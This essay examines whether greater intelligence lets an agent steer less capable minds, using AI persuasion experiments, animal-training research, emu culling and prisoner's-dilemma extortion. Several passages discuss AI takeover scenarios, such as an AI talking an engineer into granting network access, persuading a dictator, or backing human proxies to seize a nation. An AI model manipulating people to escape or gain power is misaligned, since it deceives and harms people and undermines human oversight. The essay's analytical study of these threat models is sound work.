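# Does greater intelligence give control over less capable minds?

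## The claim and what steering another mind involves

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) include a step in which a machine much more intelligent than people gets people to do what it wants. The machine has no body and may start without money or authority, so it has to act through humans, for example by talking an engineer into giving it network access or winning over a politician who can approve its data centres. Whether that step holds is as much a question about minds in general as about computers. Intelligence already differs greatly between people and animals, and less so between experts and novices or between individuals. Researchers have measured some of what these differences allow the more intelligent party to do.

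### The claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, they are intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

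Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more modest forecast on social media on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, which he said might lead to "very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). By October 2025, he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to the programme notes for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Elon Musk went further in an October 2026 post, saying that many people would be "one-shotted" by very persuasive superintelligences, possibly including himself (reproduced in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

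Altman's forecast requires only a system that beats the best human persuaders, and such systems now exist for text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Superpersuasion would require a system to be far more persuasive than the most persuasive humans, and Bostrom's superpower would require even more.

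Sceptics reply that people notice strange influence and resist it, and that being much cleverer than another creature does not make it obey. Cats, for example, often ignore people who call them. An AI may win every argument and still, as Tadepalli puts it, be unable to make people listen.

### Intelligence, power and leverage

An intelligence gap is a large difference between two agents in their ability to learn, predict and plan. This definition deliberately leaves out social success. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest, a definition that *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, calls provocative but fuzzy. If influence over people is one of those domains, a superintelligence is good at manipulating people by definition, which doesn't show whether better learning, prediction and planning would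 produce that skill. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, also objects to the link between intelligence and influence. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

Steering means reliably getting another agent, the target, to do what one has chosen, including things the target would not otherwise have done. This is close to the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power, quoted in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Steering also requires that A choose the result and be able to produce it reliably. Someone who shouts "fire" in a theatre changes what the audience does, but he is not steering them if he cannot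 choose which way they run.

Dahl's definition covers physical force, threats, trickery and honest argument, so it helps to separate these means. Persuasion is changing beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication alone. Leverage is control over things the target cares about or depends on, such as food, money, options, information or physical access.

Noggle retells a case by the philosopher Joel Rudinow that shows the difference. A man called Smith wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith tells the officer that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He does it, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Smith made the police believe he was a suicide risk, but he did not fool the officer, who already knew the plan. Knowing it did not help the officer, because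 Smith had left no workable alternative to admitting him.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving the target or bypassing the target's judgement. It overlaps with persuasion, since a lie told in conversation is both. Everyday usage is wider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion but disagree about what unites it. Some say it bypasses reason, others that it is a form of trickery, and others that it is a form of pressure. Nagging and guilt trips don't fit the first two accounts well, because the target usually knows what is going on. When a friend threatens to sulk or end the friendship, the pressure comes from a small amount of leverage over something the target values.

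*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that superhuman persuasion would be most dangerous where a few people hold most of the power, and gives the example of an AI that persuades a dictator to further its goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. The AI in this example is offering a bargain. It may argue well, but the dictator is responding at least partly to what it can deliver, and a much less intelligent negotiator offering the same things might get the same deal. Hacking and economic productivity, two other items on Bostrom's list, are also ways of gaining leverage.

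### A changed belief, a single act, lasting control

Most of the direct evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomized experiments, which assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. The control group does not receive the persuasion, and its answers show how the other participants would probably have answered without it. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true effect in about 95% of many repetitions of a study.

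Such experiments can show that a conversation changed a belief, but getting someone to act is a separate achievement. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

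With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation between attitude change and signatures could have gone unnoticed, but the details also suggest that the two were not closely linked. Filling the conversation with information about the issue changed attitudes more than other approaches did, yet it gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of the AI's effect came from getting sympathizers to do something they had not got round to doing.

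Lasting control requires more than an initial effect. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people whom AI models and human experts had tried to persuade on policy questions five to ten months earlier. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The interval excludes zero, so a small effect probably survived. In a separate experiment, an AI had raised the average charitable donation from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence. The researchers could no longer detect the effect when they gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later.

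Even a permanent change of opinion would fall well short of control. A controller has to be able to keep making new and harder demands, and have the target comply while friends, colleagues and rivals argue the opposite. One conversation about one petition does not test this. An average effect also does not show that persuasion works reliably on a particular person. An effect of 19.7 pp means about 20 extra signatures for every hundred people, which would be very useful to a campaign manager but of little use to someone who needs a particular guard to open a door tonight.

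Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a takeover may not need lasting control of anybody. One irreversible act could be enough, and a persuader free to choose among many targets needs only one of them to give in. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines an AI that backs a portfolio of human proxies and helps them take over a nation. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that every failed attempt risks leaking part of the plan.

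### The parts of steering

To steer another mind, an agent must reach it, hold its attention, predict its responses, be able to affect it, overcome its resistance and make the effect last. Intelligence helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

Reaching the target depends mostly on access. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory studies bypass this step by paying people to take part. Outside the laboratory, Hackenburg and colleagues note, login and identity checks restrict access to many of the channels through which an AI might approach someone, and these checks may get stricter as AI grows more powerful. A very intelligent system might find a way around them, but the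 channel's owner doesn't need to.

The target then has to stay in the conversation, and most people can end an unwanted chat in a second. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the persuasive conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, but the participants had volunteered and were being paid.

An intelligence gap should matter most for prediction. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), following Bostrom, lists social and psychological modelling among the things a superintelligence could excel at. With a good enough model of a person, the AI could predict how that person would respond to a joke, an offer or a threat before trying any of them. But prediction alone doesn't change what anyone does. A prisoner who knows exactly how the guard will answer every possible plea will stay locked up if the answer is always no.

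Suppose that *A* is the set of actions an agent can take and *p(a)* is the chance that the target complies after action *a*. A perfect predictor will pick the action with the highest *p(a)* but can do no better than that, so a prisoner could predict a guard's every response and still have no action that works. Greater intelligence improves the choice from the set, while leverage adds actions to it, such as payments, punishments and locked doors. Much of the disagreement about superpersuasion is about how many effective actions are available through talk alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares superpersuasion to the board game Go, where AI systems found winning strategies that the best human players had never envisioned, and suggests that there may be forms of manipulation against which people have no defence ready. That could be so, but Go has fixed rules and an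 opponent who has agreed to play, and persuasion may have neither.

The least predictable part of steering people is how much they will resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that people are often hard to move to a new ethical or political belief even when they cannot think of a counterargument, and that they might become more stubborn and suspicious in general once AI can argue well for anything. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* sets out to answer a sceptic who makes a related point, that software falls to a new exploit all at once, whereas people adapt and society resists. So far this is more conjecture than finding. Hackenburg and colleagues call the evidence for such resistance weak, since research has not found that telling readers an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive.

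AI persuasion seems to fade much as human persuasion does. Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video of a teacher, both arguing for a more generous immigration policy. Over five weeks, the chatbot's effect shrank from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196. Leverage has an advantage over persuasion here because it doesn't depend on a lasting change of mind. An employer, for example, gives staff a new reason to come to work with each payday.

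### Persuasion at scale

For a persuader who wants to move a whole population, these tasks combine into a simple product:

average shift across all targets = share reached × share who engage × shift among those who engage × share of the shift that lasts

The share reached is the fraction of the population that receives the message. The share who engage is the fraction of those people who read, watch or reply for long enough to be affected. The shift is the average change among those who engage, compared with a control group and measured in percentage points. It already includes the effects of prediction, available actions and resistance. The last factor is the fraction of that change still present on the day that matters, such as polling day. The formula treats everyone who does not engage as unmoved, and it leaves out backlash and the possibility that persuaded people persuade their friends.

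Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the result. None of the three shares can exceed 1, so a persuader who reaches only a small fraction of the population gets at most that fraction of the shift, even if everyone reached listens to the end and never forgets. The shift is also limited, because on a 100-point scale an effect of 12.9 percentage points could not grow eightfold, however intelligent the persuader is.

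A message's reach can vary far more than its persuasiveness. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while highly persuasive messages rarely beat average ones by that much. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect overall than a superb one with an ordinary audience. Tappin compares only content that exists today, and a superpersuader might exceed that range, though its effect would still be limited by the end of the scale.

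The product is of little use when the target is a single powerful person, such as a dictator or an engineer. There is no population to average over, so the relevant quantity is the chance that this person performs a particular act. An AI that would be bad at mass campaigning might still be dangerous to the few people it talks to every day.

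## How trainers steer animals by controlling food and space

The widest intelligence gaps anyone can study today are between people and other animals. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, uses these gaps to argue against Bostrom's argument. Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. He says Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but could not get it in if it didn't want to go. Some may object that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair, but Cegłowski replies that a new AI would have no body and would have to achieve its goals by talking.

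Cegłowski then replaces Hawking with Einstein, whom he describes as burly and muscular. Einstein could try force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might well win. His last example is the emu, a large flightless bird that he says beat the Australian army in the 1930s. Much of this is meant to be funny, but researchers have studied cats, carriers and emus.

### Getting a cat into a carrier

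In 2018 Lydia Pratsch and colleagues at the University of Veterinary Medicine in Vienna published a randomized trial of carrier training for cats. *Carrier Training Cats for Veterinary Visits* (Stilwell, 2018) describes the design. The researchers divided 22 healthy adult cats that lived at the university into two equal groups, balanced for age, sex and shyness around people. Every cat rode in a car for ten minutes to a mock clinic, where a researcher examined it. Only one group had training over the next six weeks, and then every cat made the trip again.

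Each cat in the training group had 28 sessions averaging eight minutes. At the four treats a minute that *Cats Trained to Use Their Carriers Find Vet Visits Less Stressful* (2019) reports, that comes to about 900 treats per cat, spread over less than four hours. Lombardi, in *Study Shows Cat Carrier Training Reduces Stress*, sets out the seven steps:

1. Using only the bottom half of the carrier, the trainer rewarded the cat for approaching, then for stepping in with its front feet, then for getting all the way in, and then for staying there.
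2. The trainer added the top, went through the same sequence again, and fitted the door at the end.
3. The trainer moved the door slightly, then closed it for longer and longer while tossing treats through.
4. The trainer lifted the carrier for longer each time, then carried it a few steps, swaying a little.
5. The cat got treats in the carrier inside a parked car with the engine off.
6. The engine ran, for longer each time.
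7. The car went for short rides, which lasted 50 to 90 seconds.

Three of the eleven cats completed all seven steps. Six reached the seventh without completing it, and two got as far as the sixth. The trainers moved a cat to the next step after six sessions even if it had not met the goal, so some cats may still have been afraid of one step when the next began.

The training still worked. Stress scores fell in both groups between the first and second trips, but the trained cats ended up significantly calmer than the controls. None of the trained cats panted or hid in the car, and eight of the eleven ate during the second ride, compared with four of the control cats. Their examinations were also shorter, and the number that resisted the rectal thermometer, which cats seem to dislike most, fell from six to two. However, the training did not make their mewing less plaintive.

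The trial measured stress and provides little evidence about obedience. A person put the cat into the carrier on both test trips, so the researchers did not measure how many cats would walk in when asked. The trial does count against the Einstein version of the argument, because the researchers got all 22 cats to the clinic before training any of them.

In a less formal example, Zazie Todd, who writes about animal behaviour, describes in The Psychologist how she taught two cats, Harley and Melina, to go into their carrier on the word "basket". The word worked only because of the training that came before it, and would mean nothing to an untrained cat. Cegłowski is therefore right that talk alone fails, but he is wrong that nothing else would have worked. Hawking needed only an assistant or a machine to hand out treats. A mind without a body would likewise need a supply of food and a way to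 deliver it.

### How conditioning works

Carrier training is a case of operant conditioning, in which an animal's behaviour changes because of what follows it. The basic tool is reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent, so a biscuit that the cat ignores is not reinforcement. In Vienna the trainers used tuna, meat sticks or biscuits, depending on each cat's taste. Finding out what a cat likes takes some understanding, but mostly the kind a trainer can get by offering two foods and watching which one the cat eats. The trainer must also have the food, and the cat must have no easier way of getting it.

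A trainer can reinforce only what an animal does, and few cats settle down on their own in a closed carrier in a moving car. Trainers therefore use shaping, also called successive approximation. They reward the nearest thing the animal already does, wait until it does that often, and then reward only something slightly closer to the goal. Understanding the animal helps most here, because steps that are too big frighten or confuse it and steps that are too small waste weeks. Vetmeduni, the university that ran the trial, advises owners in a leaflet to let the cat set the pace and to return to an easier step if it won't take part. The trainer also controls the space, deciding when the carrier's top goes on and when its door closes.

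Mistakes in timing matter more, because a reward strengthens whatever the animal did just before it. A treat that arrives ten seconds late may teach a cat to sniff the floor. The trainer has to know which movement to reward and be close enough to reward it at once. Once someone has worked out which movement to reward, a machine can deliver the food. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes an exhibit in which a chicken stepped onto a raised disc and closed a timer switch, and an automatic feeder gave it food after 15 seconds. Keller and Marian Breland were American psychologists who trained animals commercially for fairs, museums and television, and an automatic feeder cost much less than paying a trainer to reward the animals all day.

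Once the behaviour is reliable, the trainer can move to a ratio schedule, which requires several responses for each reward. The Brelands' pigs usually had to carry four or five large wooden coins to a piggy bank for one reward. If the required number varies unpredictably, animals tend to keep responding longer after the food stops. Slot machines pay out on the same kind of schedule. Trainers learn from experience how fast to raise the ratio, but the schedule only works if they can withhold the food until the animal has made the required responses.

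Of the ways to control an animal, hunger and confinement require the least insight from the trainer. A full animal will not do much for food, so trainers work before meals or restrict what the animal eats. They also limit where it can go, which cuts it off from other food and from more interesting things to do. The chicken in the Brelands' exhibit came out of a compartment when a door opened automatically, and had to go back in to eat. The Vienna cats lived on the premises, so they were readily available for sessions.

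These methods take a real but modest understanding, which an ordinary cat owner can learn from a leaflet. Animals can also condition people. A cat that cries at five every morning until somebody fills its bowl is training its owner to get up, because getting up makes the noise stop. The cat can do this without any theory of human motivation, as long as its owner can hear it.

### Where training fails

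By 1961 the Brelands had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, cockatoos and whales. They controlled what their animals ate, how hungry they were and where they could go, and they knew as much about conditioning as almost anyone alive. Some of the animals still would not do what they had been taught.

One was a tame raccoon with a good appetite. The Brelands wanted it to put coins into a metal box for a display about saving money. It easily learned to pick up a single coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out and clutch it for several seconds. When they asked for two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together and dipped them into the box for seconds or even minutes. It got no food for this, yet the rubbing grew worse until the Brelands gave up on the display.

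The pigs were more baffling because they had started well. At first a pig would run to a coin, carry it neatly to the bank and run back for another. Over weeks or months, pig after pig slowed down, dropping the coin on the way, pushing it along the ground with its snout, tossing it in the air and dropping it again. The Brelands suspected that the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them much hungrier strengthened the behaviour. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins some six feet, which was too slow to earn enough food in a day.

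They called this instinctive drift. An animal with strong instincts related to the trained behaviour gradually slides towards them, even when this delays its food or means it gets none. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may help to strip the shell from a crayfish, and pigs root in the ground. Both animals were treating the coins as food. Hunger made the drift worse because it strengthened the instincts for getting food as well as the desire for the reward.

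It is harder to say how often training fails like this, because the paper gives few rates and describes cases that the Brelands picked more or less at random from many failures. In one exhibit, chickens had to peck toy capsules off a slide, but about 20% dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor instead. Most of the others learned the task quickly.

The Brelands concluded that nobody can adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and how it lives in the wild. They said the study of natural behaviour had lately done more than learning laboratories to improve their practical control of animals. In CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalls that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while many behaviour analysts saw it as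 a desertion. B. F. Skinner, who had founded the study of operant conditioning, at first saw it that way too.

Understanding matters, and it can matter most when the trainer already has all the possible leverage. But much of its benefit to the Brelands came from choosing better tasks. They wanted a chicken to stand still on a disc, but more than half of the birds scratched at the floor, as chickens do when looking for food, so the Brelands added a four-note tune and called the exhibit a dancing chicken. At the IQ Zoo, their tourist attraction, ducks seemed to play the guitar because they dabbled at the strings, as ducks do for food. University of Central Arkansas' *Evolutionary Influences* notes that the animals there seldom did anything new to them.

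By the definition of steering used so far, the trainers failed to steer the dancing chicken, because its behaviour came from instinct and they simply accepted it. A trainer who will accept any trick that draws a crowd can succeed much more easily than one who needs an animal to put coins in a box.

### Rewards delivered inside the brain

When a trainer controls an animal with food, the trainer has to be nearby, the animal fills up, and eating interrupts the work. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) describes a method that avoids these problems by delivering both the cues and the reward directly to a rat's brain.

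Science News' *Rescue Rat* reports that researchers fitted five rats with electrodes and small electronic backpacks. Two electrodes stimulated the brain areas that process touch from the left and right whiskers, so a pulse felt to the rat like a touch on that side. Another stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in reward. As a rat reached a turn in a maze, an operator at a laptop sent a whisker pulse. If the rat turned towards the false touch, it received a reward pulse. Sanjiv Talwar, who led the work, said that rats learned this in five or ten minutes. After a week of training, they turned on cue without any reward, according to innovations-report's *Here come the Ratbots*.

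Operators could then direct a trained rat from up to 500 metres away. They sent rats through pipes, up steps, off ledges, over piles of broken concrete and up a tree. They also sent rats across brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid. This was far more control than the Brelands had over the animals they trained with coins, which followed their instincts even when they were hungry.

But even continuous stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. "They're not zombies," Talwar said, "they work with their instincts." Robin Murphy, who develops search-and-rescue robots, doubted that the rats would suit real disasters. She asked how anyone would guide a rat that was out of sight, and whether the pulses would keep it on task among distractions. *Motor Behavior Regulation of Rat Robots Using Integrated Electrodes* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers steered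 rats along a set route through a maze one metre square, but sent several commands at each decision point to make sure they went the right way.

Steering a rat by stimulating its brain takes very little intelligence from the operator, who only chooses among three signals. A later project, *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation*, aimed to have software do the training as well. A controller with direct access to a nervous system may not need a mind at all, as parasites that alter their hosts' behaviour show.

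Steering the rat took intelligence, because people first had to discover which part of the brain carries reward and build equipment small enough for a rat to wear. No rat could have done the same to a person. But the neuroscientists also had the rat in their possession and could operate on it, and the same knowledge would have given them no control over a rat loose in the sewers.

### What happened to the emus

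Cegłowski's example of the emus is different because nobody was trying to train them. In his account, the Australian army sent soldiers in fast trucks with mounted machine guns, and the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won.

In 1932 the Australian army sent three men to shoot emus in the wheat country of Western Australia, where some 20,000 of the birds had moved in and were eating and trampling the crops. The men were an artillery major, G. P. W. Meredith, and two soldiers, with two Lewis machine guns and about 10,000 rounds of ammunition. At one ambush more than 1,000 emus approached, but the gun jammed after 12 had died and the rest ran off. Meredith also mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not gain on the birds and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire.

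After about a month he claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, which is exactly ten rounds a bird. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* reports that the figure met with skepticism and that the historian Murray Johnson later ridiculed it. Even if it is accurate, the army killed only about 5% of the emus. Cegłowski is right that the campaign failed. The birds thwarted it by running in different directions, which required no understanding of machine guns.

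The state also paid a bounty for dead emus, which Australian Geographic's *Looking back* calls the most effective measure. *The Management of the Emu Dromaius novaehollandiae in Western Australia* (Riggert, 1975) records payments on about 284,700 beaks between 1945 and 1960, or roughly 18,000 a year. The bounty gave people a reason to go out and look for emus, but it did not influence the emus themselves. The emu population as a whole survived the bounty too and is stable today.

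Fences came closer to controlling the birds themselves. Western Australia had built long barriers against rabbits in the early 1900s, but they were better at stopping emus, which cannot fly. They worked well enough that the state added new sections in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to Bradby, Fitzsimons and colleagues (2014) in *Ecological connectivity or Barrier Fence?*. In the winter of 1976 the fences stopped a migration at the edge of the wheat belt, where an estimated 50,000 emus gathered, as Sexton (1976) reports in *Emus on the move*. Bradby and colleagues write that, over the years, tens of thousands of emus massing at the fence have died from starvation, bullets or poison.

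A gunner has to find each emu and predict where it will run, while people building a fence across the emus' path only need to predict that the birds will walk south in winter. The fence works regardless of how clever an emu is.

The emu story therefore supports Cegłowski's argument less than he thinks. Three men failed with one method in one month, but people then had decades to try others, while the emus' behavior stayed the same. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, makes a compatible argument that the general abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators also look useful for planning, and so for winning conflicts. But winning a conflict is easier than steering. The farmers wanted the emus to stay out of the wheat and did not need their help. An AI that needs an engineer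 to open a network connection has a harder task, because a fence that keeps him out of a building cannot make him type the password.

### From animals to people

Some of these methods work on people with little change. People also work for rewards, and it probably helps to train them in small steps and to ask for things they are already inclined to do. The petition experiments described earlier look rather like the IQ Zoo in this last respect, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

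Language lets a person understand "get in the car and I'll give you fifty pounds" the first time they hear it, without ever having done it or been paid for it, whereas getting a cat used to a carrier took 28 sessions. A speaker can also make promises and threats, or lie about rewards that don't exist, and so can try to control people without having anything to give them. Animal training may well therefore understate what a very intelligent talker could do to people. But language also helps the target. An employee who gets a strange request can ring a colleague and ask about it, while an emu that survived the guns could not warn emus in the next district.

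People can also notice that someone is training them. Unlike a cat given tuna for sitting in a plastic box, a person may ask why they are being rewarded, and may then refuse, hold out for more, or cooperate only until they are paid. Noticing is only a partial defence, since most employees know why they are being paid and go to work anyway. But it makes training a person less predictable than training a chicken, because the person can start planning too.

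The largest difference between people and these animals may be that people can leave. Every animal in these training studies lived where the trainer could reach it, and the trainer controlled its food or had put electrodes in its brain. Confinement mattered even for animals that had learned their task thoroughly. The Brelands taught chickens to hit a small baseball by pulling a loop from inside a cage, then removed the cage to photograph them. The birds jumped onto the field and chased the ball around it, and the Brelands had to put the cage back. Most adults can leave and find food, money and company elsewhere. Prisoners have much less of this freedom, and so do employees who cannot afford to lose their jobs.

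## Games and choice tasks in which one side exploits the other's learning

In a laboratory game, a researcher who sets what each move earns is somewhat like an animal trainer, with paid volunteers as the targets. The researcher can also control how much a steerer knows about the target and how many rewards it can give, which makes it easier to separate the effects of knowledge and rewards. Some of the clearest results are theorems about a simple game and require no volunteers.

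### A strategy that forces an unfair split

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

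Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, because either can punish a defection in the next round. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It produces equal scores, and theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force the other player to accept an unfair share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved them wrong. One player, acting alone, can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores. The extortionate version is:

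extorter's score − 1 = *χ* × (target's score − 1)

The 1 in this equation is what each player gets when both defect, and the extorter chooses the factor *χ*. If *χ* is 3, the extorter gains three points over the mutual-defection payoff for every point the target gains over it. The extorter can enforce this by remembering only the last round and cooperating with the probabilities in the fourth column below.

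| Last round | Extorter's points | Target's points | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from last round | (Extorter's points − 1) − 3 × (target's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the target cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

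Press and Dyson prove their result with determinants, but the table shows why it works. The fifth column is the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. The last column is always 26 times the fifth, so it averages zero too. This gives the equation above with *χ* = 3, however the target plays.

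If the target always cooperates, only the first and third rows can occur. If *x* is the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates, then *x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 7/11. The target gets 3 points when the extorter cooperates and nothing otherwise, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter averages (3 × 7/11) + (5 × 4/11) = 41/11, or about 3.73.

A target that chooses its move by coin toss each round averages 1.52 points, while the extorter averages 2.56. If the target always defects, both players average 1 point. The target scores highest by always cooperating, which also maximizes the extorter's score.

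The extorter cannot fix its own score, since the target can always pull both scores down by defecting. It also has to leave the target some reason to cooperate. As the extortion factor grows, the extorter's best possible score approaches 4.33, but the target's score falls towards 1, which the target could get by defecting.

### Adapting and refusing

A target that merely adapts tries small changes in its own play and keeps those that raise its score. Press and Dyson simulated such players against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run, the target ended at its best available score, 1.59, and the extorter at 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. The process resembles the way trainers shape an animal's behaviour, because each small step towards cooperation gives the target a slightly higher score than the last.

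Being a better learner doesn't help this target, which will only reach 1.59 sooner. Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help either. Against a player who remembers only the last round, a target who remembers the last 1,000 does no better than it could with a one-round memory. Under Ashby's law, a principle of control theory, a controller needs enough different responses to match what it has to control. The extorter easily meets this condition because the target can still only cooperate or defect.

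The extorter can therefore be less intelligent than its opponent without losing its advantage, and may be just a list of four numbers. Finding those numbers took intelligence, since researchers had studied the game for decades without noticing them, but using them takes none. Press and Dyson remark that the extorter can leave the strategy running unattended.

A target who recognises that the other player has a strategy, and might change it, can refuse extortion by always defecting. The target then gives up 0.91 points a round, while a factor-3 extorter loses 2.73. This turns the game into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both worse off. Refusing makes sense if the extorter may back down, but achieves nothing if the extorter's strategy is fixed. A simple machine that cannot change its terms might therefore extract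 more than a highly intelligent negotiator who is known to reconsider.

### How people responded to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested the theory on 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They also rewarded cooperation, but when the scores fell short of mutual cooperation, the program lost more than the student. Each point was worth ten euro cents, according to the payoffs listed in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, a reanalysis of the data.

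The extorters earned more than the students they played. The factor-3 program averaged 19.2 cents a round, and the students' total earnings imply that they averaged about 13. If the students had always cooperated, they would have made about 19 cents a round and the program 37. The generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7 cents, more than either extorter, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extorters in only 34.2%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

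Against the factor-3 program, a drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation rate cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents, close to the theoretical ratio of three to one. It is less clear whether the students withheld cooperation to punish the program. More than half said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them, but the unfairness built up gradually and was hard to spot. They also tended to copy their opponent, cooperating 81.1% of the time after it had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had not. People who do this can resist an extorter without understanding its strategy.

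People were easier to extort when they knew their opponent was a machine, provided they played for long enough. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar experiment with 256 students, which varied the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer. Among students who knew and played 500 rounds, the extorting program averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Cooperation with the extorting program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extorting program did not outscore the generous one in 60-round games or among students who did not know they were playing a computer.

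Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The result also fits the theory, since there is little point in punishing a program that will never respond. People might resist an AI more than they resisted these programs if they expected it to bargain with them.

### Extortion between people

People rarely manage to extort each other when they are in equal positions. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) found that people extorted others successfully only when finishing ahead of the other player earned an extra reward.

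Giving one player power over the others has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student in each group played the prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this central player could also replace one partner every ten rounds with a student who was waiting and earning nothing. The researchers counted central players as extorters if they cooperated clearly less than their partners but still made it profitable for the partners to cooperate. Of the central players who could replace a partner, 13 of 29 were extorters, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

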